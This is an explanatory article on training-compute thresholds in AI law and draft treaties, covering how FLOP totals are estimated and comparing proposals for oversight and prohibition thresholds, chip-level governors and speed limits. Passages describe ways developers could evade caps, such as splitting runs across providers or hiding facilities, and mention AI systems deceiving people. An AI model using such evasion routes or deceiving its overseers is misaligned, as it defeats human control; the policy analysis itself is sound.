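# Training compute thresholds in international AI agreements

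## What training compute is and why rules are tied to it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to the training run, the finished model or its developer. Most draft treaties on advanced AI that draw a line between free and restricted training use a compute threshold, and several laws already use one too. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. American and South Korean laws use 10^26.

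### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the developer feeds the network text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network computes a prediction of each next token in a step called the forward pass. The training software measures the prediction's error, then traces it back through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have reduced it. This step is called the backward pass. The software then adjusts the parameters accordingly. A large run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

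Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a public database of AI models, counts such a pair as two FLOP, which matches how manufacturers state chip speeds. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers, although a chip can do many more 8-bit operations per second.

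FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a speed, like litres and litres per minute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The newer H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s would take three months to perform 10^26 operations. A limit on FLOP/s therefore applies to equipment, whatever its owner does with it, while a limit on FLOP applies to a particular training run, however slowly the developer carries it out.

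### Estimating the total

Nobody tallies the operations one by one. The most common estimate needs two facts about a run, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at each layer of the network the software has to compute both how the error depends on the parameters there and how it depends on the values coming in from the layer before. That adds 4N. Over the whole run:

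training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but the omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025).

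DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good example because the company published far more about the run than most developers do. The model has 671 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, about 37 billion parameters' worth. Only those active parameters do any arithmetic, so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

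6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula counts only active parameters. With all 671 billion parameters, it would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times the figure for active parameters alone and well above the European threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%.

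DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit speed, and reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's own engineers, says the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which closely matches the reported figure. At the 16-bit peak of about 988 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the cluster could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, so the chips ran at about 35% of peak speed.

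The engineers report a utilisation of 39% or 44% because they count more operations than the short formula does. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token of training (they write "GFLOPS", though they mean an amount, not a speed), while the short formula gives 222 billion. Most of the difference is attention. The 39% figure includes only the attention work needed by a model that reads from left to right, which relates each token to earlier ones. The 44% figure includes all pairs of tokens, half of which such a model never uses. Engineers accept both conventions.

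| Basis of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Zhao and colleagues' cost per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours × measured speed, with the full attention grid | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours × 16-bit peak × a typical utilisation of 30–50% | 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 |

An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates could make only the estimate in the last row, and even that would require guessing the number format. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Applying a typical utilisation to the 8-bit peak would give 5.7–9.5 × 10^24, with the upper end close to 10^25.

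This spread is about what one should expect. Across 23 models that allowed both calculations, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size affects the legal status only of runs close to a threshold. Epoch AI prefers the operation count wherever the inputs are available, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it covers every training technique without special rules for each, and because developers need not disclose the model's design or the size of its data set, which are closer to trade secrets than a chip count is. They still want developers to report both estimates, since a large gap between them is a reason to look more closely.

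### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

Total training compute matters because of regularities called scaling laws. When researchers plot a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) against the number of operations used to train it, with both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by a similar proportion. For a given amount of compute, the lowest loss comes from increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate. By the 6 × N × D formula, ten times the compute is then enough to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

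Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower losses. Developers have acted on this pattern by increasing the compute used to train notable models four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

Regulators care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and compute predicts capabilities less reliably than it predicts loss. Models with lower loss have done better on tests taken together, but compute is a poor predictor of results on any single task. Heim and Koessler point to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly, and to tasks on which larger models at first did worse than smaller ones. They also stress that scaling laws summarize past training runs and may not hold for the next one.

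Scaling laws describe pre-training, but developers also train a model further before release. In this post-training stage, they refine it on examples of good answers, reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, and train it by trial and error on problems with checkable solutions. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that such work used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Yet in some cases post-training improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. They still advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, arguing that scaling laws are based on it, that the rest was small, and that other companies fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so every version would need a new count.

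A year later that advice already looked shaky. Erben and colleagues, Heim among them, estimated about 1% for the fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B but about 20% for post-training in DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, and remarked that they would probably not have foreseen the shift twelve months before. They proposed counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, at whatever stage. (The European Union has official counting rules of its own.)

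Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also complicates the sum. The weaker model can acquire abilities that took the stronger model's developer far more computation to produce. Under Erben and colleagues' proposal, the stronger model's own training does not count towards the new model's total. The computation used to run the stronger model counts only if its outputs are specific to the model being trained, so generating a data set that anyone could reuse adds nothing. In one example from their report, additional training on machine-written data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the model's original training compute.

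### The case for compute as a first filter

Training compute is one of the few quantities a lawmaker can use to govern powerful models before they cause harm, because developers have to plan for it before training. Tests for dangerous abilities can only be run once a model exists, and by then its parameters may already be open to theft or release. The number of users becomes clear only after launch.

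Erben and colleagues describe roughly how a developer's estimate of training compute improves as a run approaches. Three to twelve months before training, while arranging the infrastructure, the developer has an approximate model size and an upper limit on available chips, but its estimate is still very uncertain. One to three months before, it has a design and an approximate amount of data. Small trial runs two to six weeks before training narrow the estimate further. In the last days or weeks, the developer commits the chips to a final configuration and can state the total compute with high confidence. The run then takes two to six months. A rule that applies when the chips are committed therefore takes effect before most of the money is spent and before there is a model to steal, but also before there is a model to evaluate.

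Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on this property and several others. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate from information developers already have. It is also hard to game. A company can tune a model to score lower on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting compute while using the same methods makes the model worse.

Outsiders can also check training compute. A cloud company knows from its bills how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. However, Erben and colleagues observe that chip rental gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run, that a developer could split the work among several providers, and that a cloud company may belong to the same group as the developer it reports on. They add that about 75% of data centres are outside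 Europe, so a European regulator would depend on other governments for much of the evidence. This is one practical argument for regulating training compute by treaty.

Training compute also rises in step with spending, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming $1.80 an hour for an H100. Those estimates look low, since at the same hourly price and 30–50% utilisation, 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision would cost between $100 million and $170 million. Their point that a high threshold spares small developers holds either way, but it weakens with time. The amount of computation that a dollar buys from machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually comes within reach of smaller companies.

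Heim and Koessler stress that training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, even before allowing for algorithmic progress, which lowers the number of operations that a given ability requires. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on who might misuse a model and how well a society can defend itself. Other measures, such as capability tests, track risk more closely but are harder to apply and come later. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve attention, and that evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards their developers must adopt. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to carry out risk assessments that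 smaller platforms don't have to do.

Many others have reached the same view. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay on the AI policy news site Transformer, argues for a two-stage system in which compute selects the models to evaluate and the results decide whether a company may deploy them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, describes compute as the common initial metric for deciding which models need more oversight, and distinguishes compute thresholds from capability and risk thresholds. The agreement is a little less independent than it looks, since Heim also co-wrote the paper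 by Pistillo and colleagues.

### What a threshold can trigger

Laws can attach very different requirements to a compute threshold. The lightest is a duty to report. Under Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 until January 2025, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government and share its safety test results, but did not need permission to proceed. A threshold can also trigger broader duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

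A licensing rule goes further, because the developer may not begin training until an authority approves. The strictest rule is a ban, under which no one may train above the threshold. The threshold for a ban is called a prohibition threshold. A lower threshold, above which developers must declare a run, obtain a licence or accept monitoring, is called an oversight threshold. A treaty can contain both.

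Applying a rule to a harmless model by mistake does more damage when the rule is stricter. A reporting requirement only gives the developer paperwork, while a ban prevents the model from being built. Heim and Koessler argue that, in general, crude measures should be paired with light, provisional requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

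Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as a filter in domestic regulation of models that companies would go on to build. A prohibition threshold instead makes compute the final test, and evaluating the model cannot correct the result because the model is never built. Defenders of a prohibition can reply that if the danger lies in creating the system at all, evidence from the finished model comes too late, so a rough measure available before training is more useful than an accurate one available afterwards. Heim and Koessler's argument for a filter does not settle whether a ban should rest on the same measure.

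## The 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap and two proposals that followed

One of the earliest full drafts of an AI treaty uses training compute to define what it bans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offered governments a ready text, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, with a preamble and fourteen articles. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted it with the policy researcher Akash Wasil and released it in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit. Two proposals from 2025 also start from a compute threshold but differ on what should happen above it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which auditors would assess models above the threshold and training would stop only if they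 found the risk unacceptable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above the threshold outright.

### The two thresholds of the 2023 draft

Article II requires states to prohibit any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, called the Moratorium Threshold, and to regulate systems between that limit and 10^21 FLOP, called the Danger Threshold. Anyone developing or using a system in that range must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits.

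One H100 running at 40% of its top speed reaches the lower threshold of 10^21 operations in about a month, which costs around $1,250 at $1.80 an hour. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 in the same month for about $1.25 million. The low threshold affects more than the developers, because Article I defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold, and a single data-centre chip can do that in about a month. Article V requires states to report only "large concentrations" of such hardware, but the draft doesn't say how large.

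The ban covers the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of a system, whether civilian or military. It therefore applies to finished models as well as training runs, and the draft makes no exception for existing models. Anyone can download the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Under Article II, everyone who kept a copy would possess a prohibited system.

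Article I also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the definition excludes those operations, so a very large modern run could be counted as below 10^24 FLOP. A redraft could fix this by counting operations at any precision, as Epoch AI does.

Separately, Article II bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. A developer who reached human-level performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks with only 10^20 operations would still break the treaty. The compute threshold's main advantage is that no one has to judge what a system can do. The ban covers systems that the threshold misses, but it requires that judgment, and the draft contains no test for making it.

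Miotti (2025) explains the choice of 10^24 operations in a companion paper, *Taking control*, originally written for the 2023 summit. He describes 10^24 as roughly the size of ChatGPT and argues that systems on that scale might already be close to human level. He notes that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. He also cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028, and a 1998 extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that pointed to the 2020s. Miotti adds that better algorithms were making systems more powerful at the same compute, and that the vast majority of AI development used far less than 10^24 operations and could continue under the cap.

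These arguments support a low cap, but they don't show why it should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. Miotti treats the number as a starting point and describes two ways to get it wrong. A cap set too high would let someone build AGI outside international control, while a cap set too low would delay some safe work. (The paper swaps "low" and "high", evidently by mistake.) If the first error could cause extinction, it makes sense to err on the low side. Developers have since trained many models that the 10^24 cap would have banned, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, without causing the catastrophe that Miotti feared.

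### Who may change the numbers, and who is exempt

Three articles deal with revising the thresholds. Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. Article X provides for a yearly conference to discuss changes to both thresholds. Article VI gives an international agency the power to adjust them, but the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. Until it exists, the parties can review and discuss the thresholds, but the draft has no voting rule for changing them and no amendment procedure.

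That gap matters because, according to Article III, dangerous systems will need fewer operations over time, thanks to better algorithms and even new prompting techniques. Miotti expects the thresholds to come down, but the agency may raise the Moratorium Threshold if it finds compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Article XI allows individual states to be stricter by regulating below the thresholds or using other criteria, such as benchmark results.

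The treaty text contains no exemptions, but the companion paper proposes one for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure international laboratory that alone could train above the cap. MAGIC would also set the cap for everyone else and certify the national regulators who oversee training below it. Article VI of the treaty gives the future agency a similar research role, but Article II still requires every state to prohibit the systems the agency would study. The draft would therefore need an exemption to allow a laboratory like MAGIC.

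The two texts also differ on what a developer must do between 10^21 and 10^24. The treaty requires proof that the developer follows safeguards, while the companion paper requires "affirmative evidence" that the system itself is safe. This might mean showing that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its restrictions would cost more than $100,000. Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to provide such evidence, so the Danger Threshold could work as a ban under the companion paper's stricter requirement until they do.

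### What the draft takes from arms control

Miotti names the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 as models, along with the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a blueprint published earlier in 2023. The draft's preamble closely follows the NPT's. Both begin with the devastation that would be "visited upon all" humanity, by nuclear war in the NPT and by advanced AI in the draft, and the need to avert it. The draft's promises to negotiate an end to an arms race and to share the benefits of peaceful use also have counterparts in the NPT.

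The withdrawal clause lets a party leave after giving six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea used the equivalent NPT clause to announce its withdrawal in 2003. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that other countries have never universally recognised that withdrawal, but this did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. The six-month notice period is long enough to carry out a large training run.

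The draft's list of forbidden acts resembles that of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Article I of the CWC, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, bars states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons. The draft also requires states to report hardware, much as CWC members must submit declarations within 30 days of joining, but it sets no deadline. Both the draft and the CWC apply the same rules to every member state, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states.

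The CWC, however, bans chemical weapons and monitors their precursors, because many of those chemicals have legitimate industrial uses. Computation resembles a precursor, yet the draft bans it above a certain quantity. The draft would also take effect 60 days after only two states had ratified it, and neither would have to be a country where companies train large models.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

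A year after Miotti's draft, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Barten, 2024) proposed an agreement that would not require an immediate pause. Otto Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, wrote that many people found a global pause politically unpalatable because AGI might still be a long way off. Barten thought existing AI was far below the level at which humans could lose control of it.

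The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would therefore agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to that level. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when this had happened. Developers could continue if they showed that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002% a year, a figure Barten takes from nuclear safety.

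Scholefield, Martin and Barten then reviewed the international proposals made since 2023 and worked out the treaty in more detail. They found that most proposals regulate models by training compute. The earlier proposals in the table below include Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues to certify countries that enforce common standards, and a treaty proposed by the campaign group PauseAI.

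| Proposal | Restrictions begin | Only an international laboratory may train | Nobody may train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | above 10^24 | no such line |
| Bilge | 10^23 | above 10^23 | above 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | no such line | no such line |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | no such line | no such line |

Another proposal, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, has similar tiers but defines them by "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk rather than by a number of operations. PauseAI's trigger also includes the number of parameters and whether developers expect the model to exceed GPT-4, though the group admits that capabilities are hard to predict.

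Scholefield and colleagues observe that these thresholds are generally lower than those in national rules, such as 10^25 in EU law and 10^26 in the former American executive order, but they don't explain why. Heim and Koessler recommended higher thresholds for stricter requirements, yet the drafts that forbid training have some of the lowest thresholds, and the executive order, which only required companies to report, had the highest.

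The likely explanation is that they are trying to do different things. National lawmakers wanted to pick out a handful of the largest models and spare everyone else. Most of the treaty drafters want to stop development before it becomes dangerous, and they consider the possible loss to be enormous. If a training run has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with loss L, and its benefits are worth B, a ban is worthwhile when

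p × L > B

If the loss L is human extinction, even a very small probability p can justify a ban, and therefore a low threshold. Someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is a serious cyberattack would need a much larger p to justify the same ban. Treaties are also slow to amend, so drafters who expect algorithms to improve have a reason to set the threshold lower than current algorithms would require. These arguments don't establish the value of p at 10^24 operations, and no proposal in the review derives its threshold from an estimate of p.

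Scholefield and colleagues avoid the problem by not specifying a number. In their treaty, the safety institutes set the threshold, decide how to count compute towards it and revise it, and may add other measures. Every model above the threshold is audited during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. The institutes or other public bodies evaluate the model with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. They may also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a stated limit. Accredited private firms check the developer's security and management. If the institutes find that a model poses unacceptable risk, the state concerned must ensure that its development pauses. The treaty would also cover military models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory like MAGIC.

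Much depends on the institutes. When the review appeared in March 2025, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The review also cites a concern that institutes might be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country. In that case, an American institute and a Chinese body would each decide whether to halt their own country's companies, and each side would have to accept the other's findings.

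### The Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues are more pessimistic about testing. Aviation regulators can calculate risk from a long record of accidents and known faults, but nobody has such a record for advanced AI. Tests for dangerous capabilities can only check for dangers that someone has thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore prefer training compute, which is objective and lets regulators act early.

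The Pause Button is less clear about where to set the threshold than about why one is needed. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example of an "initial ceiling" found in regulatory proposals, and says that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. But the system it describes is meant to prevent runs above its threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a later paper that shares one author with the Pause Button and one with the Conditional Treaty, lists 10^25 as the Pause Button's prohibition threshold. On that reading, the Pause Button would have allowed DeepSeek-V3 but prohibited Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

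Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more developed rule for revising the ceiling than Miotti does. An expert panel would meet regularly, and regulators would have the power to change the number quickly. They cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. To choose the new number, the panel would track how much compute models need to reach a given level on a broad set of capability tests. If a score that used to take 10^25 operations now took 2.5 × 10^24, a panel that scaled the ceiling in proportion would cut it to a quarter of its previous level. The panel would then lower it further, because Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin while tests remain imprecise.

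This uses evaluations again, but in a more modest role. A test that misses some unknown danger may still show that methods have become four times as efficient. However, the panel would learn of the improvement only after someone had trained the better model, and it would need an honest figure for the compute used. Efficiency gains on general tests may also differ from those for dangerous abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify which tests the panel should use.

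Because the rule is only a number, hardware could in principle enforce it. The paper describes chips that keep a tamper-proof count of their operations and attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result. Adding up the receipts behind a finished model would give its total training compute, and the chips could halt a run about to exceed its limit. Such chips do not exist yet and would take several years of research. A simpler chip that stops after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence could be ready within a year, but would be easier to defeat. Better hardware alone also would not stop a developer from getting around caps on individual chips by splitting one large run into many small ones.

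### Banning compared with inspecting

An inspector can enforce a ban at a fixed number of operations by establishing how much compute went into a model, without evaluating the model itself. However, the ban treats all models above the threshold alike. Llama 3.1 405B would have been illegal under both Miotti's draft and the Pause Button at 10^25. Under the Conditional Treaty, the institutes would have examined it during development and, judging by its record since release, could have let its developer continue.

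Miotti replies that few developers come anywhere near the cap, and that those who lose out are the ones whose work creates the risk. If the cap proves too strict, the agency can lift it once it has evidence that it can proceed safely. This answer was stronger in 2023. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed cap of 10^24 restricts more and more ordinary projects, while algorithmic progress makes models below the cap more dangerous. Lowering the cap would restore protection but restrict even more projects.

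An inspection threshold can be less accurate, because if it is set too low, harmless developers face an audit but don't lose their model. The institutes can therefore set it low enough to cover many models. But the audits have to work, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are immature, that small changes to a prompt can alter the results, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Barten's limit of 0.002% a year is far beyond what such tests can measure.

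Positive results are also hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can answer questions about biology is not necessarily dangerous, although one that can't is probably no help to a would-be bioterrorist. Righetti would like tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Without such evidence, an institute that wanted to stop an expensive training run would have to rely on results that the developer could plausibly dispute.

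In 2023, Miotti made a sharper version of this argument against companies' voluntary safety policies. Tests would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios and abilities, and no such list exists. Users regularly discover new abilities in models long after release. And if a test reveals a danger, nobody has a reliable way to remove it from the model. The Conditional Treaty addresses part of this criticism by giving the decision to public bodies and making the halt binding. Scholefield and colleagues propose additional checks to address the weakness of the tests, including checks on security and on how the developer manages risk. These make carelessness less likely, but they can't show that a model is safe. One reader of Barten's article objected that the plan amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. Barten replied to another critic that the article only outlines a solution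 and that others must fill in a great deal, including when to pause.

Enforcement doesn't clearly favour either approach. Whatever rule applies above the threshold, someone has to find the training runs that exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this gets harder as the threshold falls, because smaller facilities are easier to hide. So although a low inspection threshold puts little burden on honest developers, it takes a lot of work to enforce.

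The two approaches differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. Under a ban, training stays illegal until someone shows that it is safe. The Conditional Treaty is ambiguous. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next requires a pause if they determine that it does. These requirements conflict when the institutes are unsure. Under the first, training has to stop, so with present methods the treaty comes close to a ban above its threshold. Under the second, training continues, even if the auditors have failed to find a danger.

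## Keep the Future Human and A Narrow Path: limits on total operations and on speed

Two later plans ban training above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold in Miotti's 2023 draft, and add a limit on speed. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) called for hard limits on the total computation that goes into a neural network and on how fast the network runs. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. His expanded edition of March 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes figures for both limits. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI, published the other plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

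| | Keep the Future Human | A Narrow Path |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, total operations | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban, speed | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model | 10^19 FLOP/s, probably for a facility |
| Oversight, total operations | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Oversight, speed | 10^18 FLOP/s, for running a model and for clusters | 10^17 FLOP/s, for cloud providers and data centres |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the two bans in *A Narrow Path*, and ControlAI's policy documents give the two lower figures.

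Aguirre notes that 10^27 operations was more than any developer had yet used to train a model, so his cap, unlike the 2023 draft, would have left every model of early 2025 legal. He draws the line ahead of existing systems because he thinks governments would find it very hard to withdraw a model once it had spread. The cap would still let a developer use fifty times as many operations as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25. Aguirre concedes that a computation limit is unlikely to prevent AGI capable of serious disruption unless the limit is quite low. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement sets a low one, at 10^24.) He relies on the cap to stop superintelligence, and on liability law and licensing to deal with everything below it.

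Under Aguirre's plan, developers would report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates. They might also need a licence, depending on the model's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before training a system strong in all three, they would need a national authority to approve its safety plan. They would also be strictly liable for any harm the system did, meaning that nobody would have to prove fault. They could avoid strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it stayed at no more than a tenth of each cap.

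ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, sets out the licensing part of *A Narrow Path*. Developers would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP/s. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product added no significant capability. Some prohibitions would apply regardless of compute, including those on AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments in any country, adds that the regulator could delete the systems of developers who broke these prohibitions and pursue the developers criminally.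 Neither document mentions the ban at 10^27.

### What the speed limits apply to

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the top speed of about 100,000 H100s, applies to running a finished model. He defines the speed as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one. A developer could legally train on a faster cluster if the total stayed below 10^27 FLOP. His lower figure of 10^18 FLOP/s covers training hardware, because chips in a high-speed cluster of that size would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but the B200 figure is correct only for 4-bit calculations. At 16 bits, the precision Aguirre adopts as his standard, reaching that speed takes about 450 B200s.

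The reason for limiting how fast a model runs is that people cannot supervise something that thinks much faster than they do. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine managing a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times the manager's speed. He estimates that producing text at the pace of human thought, about seven tokens a second, takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. On that estimate, a system at his cap could run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a person, a far larger gap than the one in his example.

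The true gap is probably wider. Aguirre's estimate assumes that GPT-4 uses 560 trillion operations per token. At two operations per active parameter, GPT-4 would need 280 trillion active parameters, about 700 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so "trillion" is probably a slip for "billion". Llama 3.1 405B needs only about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write seven tokens a second. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined output of all running copies could be about 18 million times as fast.

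The cap is much tighter for models that reason at length before answering. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the proposed limit. The cap would therefore hold o3 to roughly human speed, while another kind of system could run millions of times faster under the same cap.

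As a rule of thumb, Aguirre equates a model's running speed with the total speed of the cluster it runs on. By that measure, a company that served millions of customers from one cluster of 200,000 H100s would break the limit. His formal definition gives a different result because it counts only computation that could affect a given output, and one customer's conversation normally doesn't affect another's. A treaty would have to choose between the two. The rule of thumb is much easier to check, but it would restrict a company for having many customers.

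In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI would apply the lower speed limit to cloud providers and data centres, whatever they compute. Koopmanschap and Barten record the ban at 10^19 only as a processing speed, but it most likely limits a facility's capacity, as the lower figure does. If so, nobody could operate a site with more than about 10,000 H100s, for training or anything else.

### How the two limits work together

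Where both limits apply to training, the largest possible run is the smaller of two amounts:

largest run = the total cap, or speed limit × utilisation × time

A cluster running nonstop at the speed limit would reach the total cap in 116 days under Aguirre's plan (10^27 FLOP at 10^20 FLOP/s) and in about three years and two months under ControlAI's (10^27 FLOP at 10^19 FLOP/s). Each plan's oversight thresholds for total operations and speed have the same ratio as its limits.

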